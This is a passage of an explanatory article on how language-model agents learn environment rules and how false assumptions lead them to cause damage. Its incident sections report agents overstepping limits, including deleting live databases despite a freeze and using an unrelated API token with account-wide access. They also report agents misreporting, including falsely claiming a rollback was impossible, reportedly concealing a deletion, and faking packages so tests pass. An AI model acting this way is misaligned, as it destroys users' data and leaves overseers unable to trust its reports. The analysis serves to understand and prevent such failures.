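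That result is now out of date. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs with its better score when it gets only two. In July this difference was about zero or negative. By October, leading models gained two to three objectives out of 21 from the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting.

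GPT-6 Astra also discovered how powerful one card was. The best human player had exploited the card too, while earlier models had used it without realising its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the benchmark is meant to measure.

An outside audit in July found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors recommended forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted, so the later gains came without that help. Those gains show that a frozen model can now improve modestly through practice, using little more than its own notes.

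### What these methods need from an environment

Learning during a task requires experiments. In the MG-C and MG-M episodes on the development layouts, EvoBelief ran 458 experiments, and a failed one used only a few steps. *EvoBelief* suggests limiting risk or requiring human approval where an experiment could do lasting damage.

The same action in the same state must also give the same result each time. OPINE-World handles only deterministic environments, and Schema's replay checks for exact agreement with the record. Suppose an agent in Schema meets the sticky door, which opens on four tries out of five. A program that predicts the door will open every time would be wrong about ten times in 50 tries, even though pushing usually works. The model might then invent a complicated condition to explain the random failures. An agent in such an environment needs rules with probabilities and a statistical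 test of whether they fit.

Finally, the agent must be able to see what its action did. In one DiscoveryWorld task, EvoBelief had to learn which soil nutrients make seeds grow. An early version found the right rule but discarded it after a plot with the right nutrients stayed bare. Growth also requires a seed in the plot, and the environment does not show whether one is there.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) addresses both randomness and hidden facts. A language model writes a program that includes the hidden state, and the harness keeps many guesses about what that state might be. The harness scores the program by how well the guesses predict what the agent sees, so a program that is nearly right scores higher than one that is far off. The method performs about as well as one that can look up the hidden state after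 each episode. However, a person has to specify in advance what kinds of facts the state contains, and the method does worse the less it is told about what things in the environment mean.

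## Does further training teach discovery, or only the rules of the training environments?

EvoBelief learned that an ALFWorld agent must stand at the open fridge to cool something, and it stored that rule in the harness. Training changes the model's weights, so a trained model can use such a rule in any harness. Training may also help the model more generally, by improving its predictions of what an action will do or by giving it a habit of trying uncertain commands and revising its beliefs when they fail.

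Further training might teach a model the rules of its training environments, better prediction of which actions will work, or a habit of testing commands. Each raises the success rate on the training tasks, so only new environments can distinguish them. Suppose that in a new house food cools on the windowsill and not in the fridge. A model that knows only the old rule will keep going to the fridge. Better prediction helps only to the extent that the new house resembles earlier ones. An agent that habitually tests commands can discover that the windowsill works, as long as failed attempts do no harm.

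### Imitating experts who rarely fail

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning on records of expert runs. For each recorded state sᵢ and expert action aᵢ, training reduces the loss

−log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out that such a model never observes the results of the actions the expert did not take. The demonstrations for ALFWorld are optimal, so nobody in them tries to pick up a knife while holding a mug. A model can copy these runs perfectly without learning that the agent can hold only one object.

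This gap matters once the model makes a mistake, because it then reaches situations that no expert was in, and its errors compound. The small model in GroundAct fits this pattern. From demonstrations, it learned how to use tools far better than it learned when to recruit a partner.

Agents sometimes issue inadmissible commands even when they are given a list of the admissible ones. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, agents saw the current list at every turn. In held-out ALFWorld runs, 0.5 per cent of their replies had the wrong format, and another 11.8 per cent were correctly formatted commands that were not admissible.

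### Learning from reward in GLAM

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment itself, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's runs now include its own failed commands, but these influence training only through the reward.

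Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) presented an early demonstration, GLAM, in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in a gridworld described in text. The gridworld had six commands, such as "turn left" and "toggle", and tasks such as going to an object or unlocking a door with the key of the same colour. The prompt listed the commands, and the software chose among them using the probabilities the model assigned, so the agent could not issue any other command.

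The model reached a success rate of 80 per cent after 250,000 steps. A version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20 per cent after 1.5 million steps, so pretraining made learning much faster.

Carta and colleagues then changed the vocabulary without any further training. Nouns absent from the training tasks, such as "tree", had no effect on the agent's success. Invented names such as "faze dax" reduced it by 13 per cent. But replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", reduced it by 87 per cent, to 0.12. The untrained model scored 0.01 on the same test, so a little of the training carried over. When the researchers translated everything into French, the agent succeeded at the simplest navigation task 2 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for random choices.

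The agent had evidently learned to navigate around objects regardless of their names, but this skill depended on the particular words used for its actions. An agent that habitually tested which actions work could have tried "move ahead" once and seen that the command moved it.

GLAM also compares reinforcement learning with imitation. On the simplest task, the agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent with invented names. An agent trained on the runs of a flawless program succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent with invented names. Reinforcement learning produced the better agent in both conditions, but the invented names lowered the two agents' success rates by similar amounts.

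### High ALFWorld scores with the admissible actions listed

A reward that arrives only at the end of a run doesn't show which actions earned it. One common method, GRPO, runs the model several times on the same task and gives each run an advantage

A = (R − mean) / std

where R is the run's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely. If two runs out of eight succeed and earn a reward of 10 each, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Each successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run has −0.58. Every action in a successful run gets the same credit, including the pointless ones.

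*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) refines this with GiGPO, which also compares actions that different runs took from the same state. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back, clicks on the right one and succeeds. Another moves to the next page of results and fails. Because all three choices started from the same search page, GiGPO can rank the right product first, the wrong product second because success came later, and the next page last.

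The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded in 86.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks after training with GiGPO, compared with 72.8 per cent after training with GRPO and 4.1 per cent without training. The seven-billion-parameter version reached 90.8 per cent with GiGPO. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports 93.65 and 96.30 per cent for models of these two sizes. Invalid actions also become rare. *PGPO* (2026), which describes a related method, reports that they made up 0.33 per cent of all actions in the ALFWorld training data and 0.04 per cent in the last 30 training steps.

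These scores are weak evidence about discovery, because the prompt Feng and colleagues used lists the admissible actions at every step. In one of their transcripts, the trained agent picks up an egg and carries it to the microwave. It then wrongly reasons that the egg is still on the countertop, but it notices "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" on the list and chooses it, which is the right action.

The reward may even discourage experiments. Feng and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and subtract 0.1 for each invalid action. Even this small penalty can have a large effect when every run in a group fails. Suppose that all eight runs fail, and that one agent tried two commands that the environment rejected. If the penalties count towards each run's total, that run has a reward of −0.2 and the others have 0. Its advantage is then −2.65, because dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies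 the difference. The resulting update against that agent's behaviour is stronger than the update in favour of a successful agent's behaviour in the earlier example. Feng and colleagues warn that this scaling can exaggerate updates from groups with little variation. They also test a version without it, which scored about the same in ALFWorld.

### Penalising repeated observations

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises repeated observations. The agent loses one fortieth of the success reward whenever it receives an observation it has already seen in the same run. Since every failed action in ALFWorld produces the same message, the agent is penalised for each failed action after the first.

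Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B were trained for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty, to isolate its effect. The table gives percentages for rooms that were in the training data and for rooms that were not.

| Measure | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | New, no penalty | New, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
| Target object found | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |
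| Actions that were admissible | 68.0 | 82.4 | 67.8 | 81.9 |
| Failures followed by an admissible action | 47.2 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 64.2 |

The penalised agent searched more widely and recovered from failures more often, in both new and familiar rooms. However, each column comes from a single training run. The prompt also listed the admissible actions, so part of what the agents learned was to choose from that list.

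After full training, the penalised agent completed 95.3 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 94.5 per cent in new ones, compared with 89.1 and 82.8 per cent for an agent trained with GiGPO. In familiar rooms the penalised agent broke slightly more preconditions (41 compared with 37), but only 10 were exact repeats of a command that had already failed, compared with 19 for GiGPO. This suggests that it used feedback better. In new rooms, though, it followed a failure with an admissible action less often than the GiGPO agent did (64.6 per cent of the time compared with 78.1).

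The paper's best-known comparison is probably too favourable to the penalised agent. In that comparison, GiGPO repeated itself in 45.3 per cent of steps and the penalised agent in 11.5 per cent. In the more detailed tests, repeated observations made up 16.7 per cent of GiGPO's steps and 8.7 per cent of the penalised agent's. The two measures differ, but both agents' runs were also much shorter on average in the detailed tests, so the results must come from different evaluations.

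Dupty and colleagues argue that avoiding failed commands loses no information, because a failure leaves the state unchanged and returns a familiar message. That is true only if the agent learns nothing from a failure beyond the message. An agent may need several failures to work out a rule such as the one-object limit, and the penalty would apply to these useful experiments too, as well as to a second push on a door that sometimes sticks. The method is therefore better suited to environments whose rules the agent can learn over thousands of training runs than to those it must work out on the spot.

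### Training on the results of other actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues address the gap in expert data directly. At each state in an expert run, the agent also tries several other actions, and the software records what happens. They call this early experience. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict each result by reducing

−log p(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the state that followed action a in state s. The same model then trains on the expert's actions, so what it has learned about consequences can influence its choices.

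Training a model to predict the outcomes of actions targets affordances more directly than imitation does, because the model can then compare a predicted outcome with the intended one. For ALFWorld, the researchers turned 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 training examples by adding eight alternative actions to each step. One example pairs "examine drawer 1" with "Nothing happens", a failure that an expert's run would be unlikely to contain. But the researchers drew the alternatives from ALFWorld's list of admissible actions, so the data cover far fewer failures than free experimentation would.

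A second method, *self-reflection*, has the model compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better. In a WebShop example with a $20 budget, the model explains that a $15 blue shirt is within budget but a $30 red one is too expensive. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

The table gives success rates in per cent, first on familiar kinds of task and then on held-out ones. In ALFWorld, the held-out tasks take place in new rooms. BFCLv3 tests the use of software tools over several turns. In its held-out tasks, a needed function or an argument is missing, or there is a lot of irrelevant data.

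| Benchmark and model | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1, then 74.2 | 83.6, then 77.3 | 85.9, then 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1, then 64.1 | 82.8, then 70.3 | 82.0, then 71.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5, then 63.3 | 85.9, then 78.1 | 85.2, then 72.7 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3, then 5.3 | 25.3, then 8.9 | 29.3, then 13.8 |
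| BFCLv3, Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7, then 7.6 | 29.3, then 12.9 | 32.0, then 8.3 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0, then 6.7 | 20.0, then 7.6 | 20.0, then 8.0 |

Both methods beat imitation in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, the gain from world modelling was 5.4 points in familiar rooms and 14.8 points in new ones. The improvement seems to depend on seeing the real results of actions. When Llama 3.1 8B instead wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives, its score in familiar ALFWorld rooms fell from 80.5 to 74.2 per cent. Training it to prefer the expert's actions over the alternatives, without showing it what the alternatives led to, raised the score only to 82.8 per cent.

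On BFCLv3, no model completed more than 14 per cent of the held-out tasks. These tasks come closer to discovery than new rooms do, because in some of them an agent may have to notice that a function it expects is missing. The benchmark averages the results of those tasks with results from tasks that add irrelevant data, so some of the failures must have other causes.

Early experience also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. After further training with GRPO, the imitation-trained models scored between 91.4 and 93.8 per cent in ALFWorld, while those with early experience scored between 96.9 and 99.2 per cent.

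*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training a model to predict outcomes. On τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation, the share of invalid tool calls (such as calls to made-up tools) fell from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent. In ALFWorld, "invalid or inefficient" actions fell from 59.3 to 39.5 per cent. The ALFWorld result is harder to interpret because the inefficient actions include "look" and "examine", which gather information. Dupty and colleagues found that their more successful agent used "examine" about five times as often as the GiGPO agent.

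### AGWM and a graph of prerequisites

A model that predicts outcomes can still miss preconditions. If mining usually yields stone in its data, it may predict stone even for an agent without a pickaxe. *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit record of prerequisites to a small recurrent world model, which is not a language model. The record is a graph in which, for example, an arrow runs from "wooden pickaxe" to "stone". At each step the system tracks what the agent has achieved, which prerequisites it has met, and which achievements are within reach because all their prerequisites are met.

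In Craftax, a crafting game with four tiers of tools, the system recognised 98.6 per cent of the events that changed which actions were possible, compared with 2.5 per cent for a standard world model. After training on only the lower two tiers, the system recognised 87.9 per cent of such events on the upper two. The researchers did not run the standard model on this second test.

AGWM shows how useful a graph of prerequisites can be, but the system doesn't discover the graph. The researchers designed one by hand for each environment, and the system trained on the environment's true record of which actions were possible. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such graph or record. Tracking changes in the graph also contributed less than the main results suggest. In a simple key-and-door game, the tracking graph reduced the average prediction error from 9.19 to 5.23 (in thousandths),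 but a graph frozen in its starting state already reduced it to 5.76. In Craftax and its predecessor Crafter, the graph did not reduce prediction error.

### Training agents to explore

Other researchers try to train exploration itself. An agent could memorise the rules of one environment, so they vary the tasks or reward the agent for what it finds out.

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks that require the agent to gather information, including Twenty Questions, Mastermind, Battleship and a murder mystery. Their method, Paprika, samples many varied attempts at each task and trains the model to prefer the best attempt over a randomly chosen worse one. The trained model then attempts new tasks with its weights fixed, so it can adapt only by using the information in its prompt.

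Generating attempts is expensive, so Paprika favours groups of tasks where the results vary most relative to the average score. If an agent succeeds with probability p and success earns one point, this measure is

√((1 − p) / p)

It is 3 when the agent succeeds one time in ten and 0.33 when the agent succeeds nine times in ten. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the agent can solve but usually doesn't.

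Tajwar and colleagues report that the trained models also improved on groups of tasks they had not been trained on. This is evidence for a general skill of gathering information. But in most of the games the player knows the available moves from the start and lacks only a fact, such as a secret word or the location of a ship. The cellular automaton task comes closest to learning an environment's rules, because the agent has to infer how a row of cells changes from one step to the next.

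Rewarding exploration across several attempts is the idea behind LaMer, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. An action's return includes the rewards of later attempts:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ 0.6ᵐ⁻ⁿ g⁽ᵐ⁾

where g⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from the current attempt and the sum runs over the later attempts m. Suppose the agent fails its first attempt but learns something that lets it earn 10 points on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first attempt nothing. LaMer credits it with 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, ignoring the discount within each attempt, so a failure that produces useful information becomes worth having.

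Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of runs for each. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained little from extra attempts. In Minesweeper, for example, one of them succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 51.6 per cent with three. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in WebShop. The researchers also report that LaMer did better on harder and previously unseen tasks.

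LaMer trains the agent to use its failures, which is closer to discovery than anything in GiGPO's objective. But its agents still depend on restarting from the same position, which an agent working on someone's files usually can't do.

### Where the training environments come from

Teaching a model a general habit of discovery takes many environments with different rules, and writing them by hand is slow. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes two ways to generate them. Symbolic synthesis defines the rules in programs, so software can check the results. Neural synthesis uses a neural network to simulate the environment by predicting what each action does.

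Neural synthesis, in which a language model simulates the environment, can produce almost unlimited variety. Its weakness for teaching discovery is that a simulated kitchen, for example, will tend to work as a language model expects, so the agent may never meet a rule that contradicts its prior. Paprika uses a language model as the environment for conversational games such as Twenty Questions. For games with fixed rules, Tajwar and colleagues found ordinary programs more reliable.

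According to the survey, researchers have good methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less to measure how diverse or realistic such environments are. Diversity matters most for teaching discovery, because an agent trained in a thousand kitchens with the same carrying limit can learn that limit without learning how to discover a different one.

### What the held-out tests measure

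Current evidence suggests that training mainly teaches agents the rules of the training environments, along with a skill at predicting outcomes that carries over to similar environments. The strongest held-out scores, such as the penalised agent's 94.5 per cent, come from new ALFWorld rooms that follow the same rules, so an agent that had memorised every rule could do equally well without discovering anything. Agents did much worse when researchers changed the actions, as with GLAM's synonyms and the missing functions in BFCLv3.

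Paprika and LaMer are the best evidence that training can also teach exploration. They show that the right reward makes agents better at gathering information and at using earlier failures, including on some unfamiliar tasks. They do not yet show that these agents can find out which actions a new environment allows, because most of their tasks make the available actions clear from the start.

The results above also come from small language models, with at most eight billion parameters. Leading models already do well in ALFWorld without a special harness, so such training could affect them differently.

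A more direct test would train agents without a list of admissible actions and then change a rule. EvoBelief's MiniGrid tasks, in which the matching key never opens the door, would suit this test. If an agent trained to explore stopped trying the matching key sooner than the same model did before training, it would have learned something about discovery. If it kept trying for longer, training would instead have strengthened its prior belief that the matching key opens the door.

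## How do false assumptions about software lead agents to cause damage?

An agent that acts on a false assumption on a working computer can erase files or give the user false information, whereas an agent that tries the wrong key in MiniGrid only wastes a step. The agent may wrongly assume that a control or tool exists, that a task is possible, that a command worked, or that it knows whether an action is reversible.

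### Buttons that a website doesn't have

In November 2026, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied web agents that try to use parts of a page that aren't there (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*). They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, their software listed the actions that the page allowed, such as clicking a particular link, and the model had to choose one. The researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated.

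The model took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes and hallucinated 32.6 per cent of them. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Most often, the model invented elements with names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which fitted its plan but didn't match the page. Search boxes are a convention in Norman's sense, and the model relied on that convention even when the list didn't include one. However, the software may have caused some of these errors, because the study would count an attempt to use a real search box as a hallucination if the software had failed to list it.

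The list was in the model's prompt, so the model didn't have to discover anything. This was a failure of action grounding, and it happened more often than in ALFWorld, where fine-tuned agents with a similar list chose inadmissible commands in about 12 per cent of their replies. The rate does not describe current leading models, although Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models also invented page elements.

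The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the next action would be a hallucination. Given one step that led to a hallucination and one that didn't, the probe told them apart about 80 per cent of the time, using only activations from before the model began writing.

They also changed the model's behaviour by shifting its activations along a direction found with a similar probe. This corrected 85 per cent of the hallucinations but turned 7 per cent of the valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6 to about 9.6 per cent, and the correction would have introduced about half of the remaining errors.

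Aghzal and colleagues could not explain why the model hallucinates. When they strengthened or weakened selected network components, the best combination fixed only 8.9 per cent of the hallucinations. The model also used different information for different choices. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same element before and could copy the name from the history, so scrambling the list made little difference. When the researchers deleted the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented an element in only 38 per cent of cases.

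The correction also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a structured data format, to numbered lines. The probe had evidently learned something about the format as well as about hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about two other methods that adjust activations, because their developers tested them only on the tool configuration used for tuning. Anyone using such a probe as an alarm would need to retest it after each change to the harness.

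### Invented tools and invented values

Many software agents call tools instead of clicking on pages. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape* separates tool-selection hallucination, in which an agent calls an irrelevant or nonexistent tool, from tool-usage hallucination, in which it makes up a parameter or value.

A harness can easily catch a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking every call against the agent's existing register of tools and their arguments, which requires no access to the model. But this check works only if the model issues a call. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models that lack the right tool, using a set of 296 tools. In one condition, the model has no tools and is asked a question such as what time it is in Park Forest Village. Some models make up both a clock function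 and its answer. In the other condition, the model has only tools that cannot answer the question. According to the paper, improving a model's reasoning makes it invent tools more often. GPT-5.4 Mini showed a similar pattern in RoboAbstention.

Agents have more trouble noticing invented parameter values than wrong tool choices. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that hallucinated parameters lowered task success by over 12 per cent in most cases, while choosing the wrong tool lowered it by less than 8 per cent. Agents often noticed that they had the wrong tool and switched to another, but after a call with a bad parameter, they tended to trust the response and carry on.

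*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes how a false assumption can lead to a false report. Qwen3-32B had twelve tools for analysing data from a simulated factory, and the tools accepted any text as an identifier. When someone asked about defects at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier for it. The database had no records under that name, so the tool returned an empty result. The model took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers.

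The agent could have exposed the error by first requesting a list of valid stations. The designers could also have made the tool return "unknown station" instead of an empty result. ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" message at least shows an agent that something went wrong, but an empty list of defects suggests that there are none.

### Computer tasks that cannot be done

Some requests are impossible with any tool. *CURA* (2026), which describes an alarm system for agents that operate computers, gives examples such as using a program version that was never released, a feature an application lacks, or a remote service while offline.

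OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, includes some impossible tasks, but the prompt may warn the agent about them. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), the prompt for a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent includes an instruction to write a particular marker if it meets contradictory requirements or a fundamental barrier. RoboAbstention showed that such a warning can greatly increase abstention, so a good score with the warning reveals little about what an agent would do when a user unknowingly asks for something impossible.

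CURA prompts a planning model to say at the outset if it suspects a task is impossible, but to write a plan anyway. A second agent then tries the plan and confirms the suspicion only if the attempt fails. This is sensible when the planner's knowledge may be out of date, for example because an application has gained a feature since the model was trained. But an agent looking for a feature that doesn't exist may do harm by installing software or changing settings, and it may have more to undo the longer it persists.

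*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) builds impossible tasks automatically. Its software, FeasiGen, takes a task that agents can solve, finds a capability the solution depends on, and removes it. Researchers can then run the same agent on both versions. An agent that recognises the problem should stop only when the capability is missing, whereas one that is merely cautious will refuse both. RoboAbstention could not distinguish between these two kinds of agent. The paper also notes that most evaluations reward agents for persisting and finishing, and rarely test whether they stop when they should.

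In code repositories, an agent can make an impossible task look finished. Suppose it must get a program running but cannot obtain one of the outside packages the program depends on. It could write an empty package with the same name, and a test that checks only whether the program starts would pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) warns that such errors can go unnoticed as people review less of the code that agents write. It also argues that any reported success on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut. That is slightly too strong, because an agent could also make an honest attempt and report success without noticing that it failed, which blocking shortcuts would not prevent.

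### Moving files into a folder that was never created

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the database's summary, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

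Moving files on Windows can destroy them if the destination folder doesn't exist. The move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file moved then takes that same name and replaces the one before it, until only the last file is left.

In ALFWorld, an action with an unmet precondition does nothing. In Gupta's case, the files could be moved safely only if the folder existed, but the commands apparently ran without it and did something else. Gupta therefore lost his files to the same kind of mistake that only wastes a turn in a text game, such as acting as though an object is in hand when it isn't.

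The agent falsely believed that the folder existed. It could have checked by listing the parent folder after trying to create the new one, or by moving a single file and looking for it. The files were lost only because the agent also had permission to run move commands on Gupta's originals and nothing prevented overwriting.

A comment in the Hacker News discussion *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta started as anuraag2601, quotes the agent's message to him. The agent wrote that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, that the files had gone to an unknown location, and that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If the moves had overwritten the files, this second report was also wrong, because the files no longer existed.

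### A rollback that the agent said was impossible

The same month, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). By SaaStr's account, some database queries returned no results, and the agent then ran destructive commands.

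Lemkin's team had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. The team had written eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

It is unclear what the agent believed when it ran the commands. It later wrote that it had panicked, but models generate such explanations from the conversation record, and this one may not describe what caused the agent's actions. If it assumed from the empty results that the database held nothing of value, counting the records would have corrected that assumption.

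There is better evidence about what happened next. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data. Two months earlier, Replit had launched a feature for restoring an app's code and database together (Soto, 2025, *Replit App History*). The database provider typically kept the history for up to seven days.

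In this case the agent overlooked an existing feature, which it could not look up because it lacked access to Replit's internal documentation. The false claim did not cause the deletion, but if Lemkin had believed it for long enough, the history might have expired, making the loss permanent.

Replit responded by separating the two databases, giving the agent access to the documentation, and developing a mode in which it could plan without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses its own.

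### A deletion that reached the live system

A case from April 2026 involved a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. The agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of the sequence:

1. The agent was working in staging, a version of the system for testing, when it came across a problem with mismatched credentials.
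2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
4. The token in fact gave access to everything in the account, so Railway accepted the command.
5. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it immediately.

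The agent later wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. It could have looked up which services used the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked Crane. The wrong guess led to a loss because the token gave access to the whole account and the deletion ran without any delay or confirmation.

Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. An agent that had learned about deletion from the website would have wrongly expected to be able to undo one made through the API. Railway's API documentation did state that the deletion was permanent, as an employee told another customer in *Postgress volume lost*. That customer describes in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* how they deleted the wrong live volume with the same command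 on 13 April while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes.

Crane also wrote, mistakenly, that his most recent usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later restored all the data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps its own copies elsewhere in case of disaster. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

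In September 2026, another agent was wrong about which files its commands would reach. Claude Code was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, deleting files there. In a since-deleted Reddit post, which is the source for TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, the developer counted 48,218 files lost in 103 seconds. The agent also damaged the project's local version history beyond repair.

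The developer had reportedly told the agent to modify only the test copy. An agent that mistakes a link for a folder can try to follow that instruction and still destroy the original. Checking for links before deleting anything would have exposed the error.

### Why an agent's reports become unreliable

People who leave an agent to work alone usually learn what it did from its final report. The model writes that report from its context, which includes its instructions, its plan, its commands and the responses to them. If a command fails but the response doesn't show it, or the model misreads the response, the rest of the context still describes a plan going well. The model may then take further steps that assume the command succeeded, which makes the mistaken account look more consistent.

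Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help, because it can answer from the same context. The agent needs a new observation, such as a folder listing, a count of records or a test that actually uses the missing package. Ideally, the user or the harness obtains this directly rather than relying on the agent's description.

A false report of this kind differs from deliberate deception, in which an agent makes a statement to mislead despite having information that contradicts it. An agent's later actions can help distinguish the two. Gemini CLI tried to move files into the missing folder, which would have made no sense if it had registered that the folder didn't exist, so its implied claim of success was probably a mistake.

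The Replit case is more ambiguous. SaaStr describes the agent as lying about the rollback and trying to conceal the deletion. Missing documentation could fully explain the false statement about the rollback, and Nolan reports that Lemkin thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for any attempt to conceal the deletion, since the agent had issued the commands itself. Similarly, an agent that writes a fake package because the real one is missing, then reports an ordinary success, is leaving out something it had registered.

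Internal probes do not yet settle such questions. The probe that Aghzal and colleagues trained can predict that a model will name a missing element, but this doesn't show that the model represents the element as missing. The probe may instead detect features of pages on which the model tends to make mistakes.

When an agent notices a failure, it can report it accurately even if the damage is severe. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one in July. The agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data, but the developer knew that some was missing.

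### Are backups and access limits the real problem?

Many engineers would blame these losses on poor backups and excessive access. On this view, agents will make mistakes just as people do, and a well-run system should survive them. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume shows that the danger predated the PocketOS agent. The Stack dismissed the Replit affair as largely a social media storm, because backups existed and Lemkin had relied on the model's statement that he couldn't use them. Crane himself blamed Cursor and Railway, and called for narrower tokens, separate backups and confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone.

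The incidents support much of this argument. If the PocketOS token had been able to manage only web addresses, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent believed. Separate databases would also have protected Lemkin's live data. Some users choose to give up protection. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions, but some programmers let it act alone, partly to save time.

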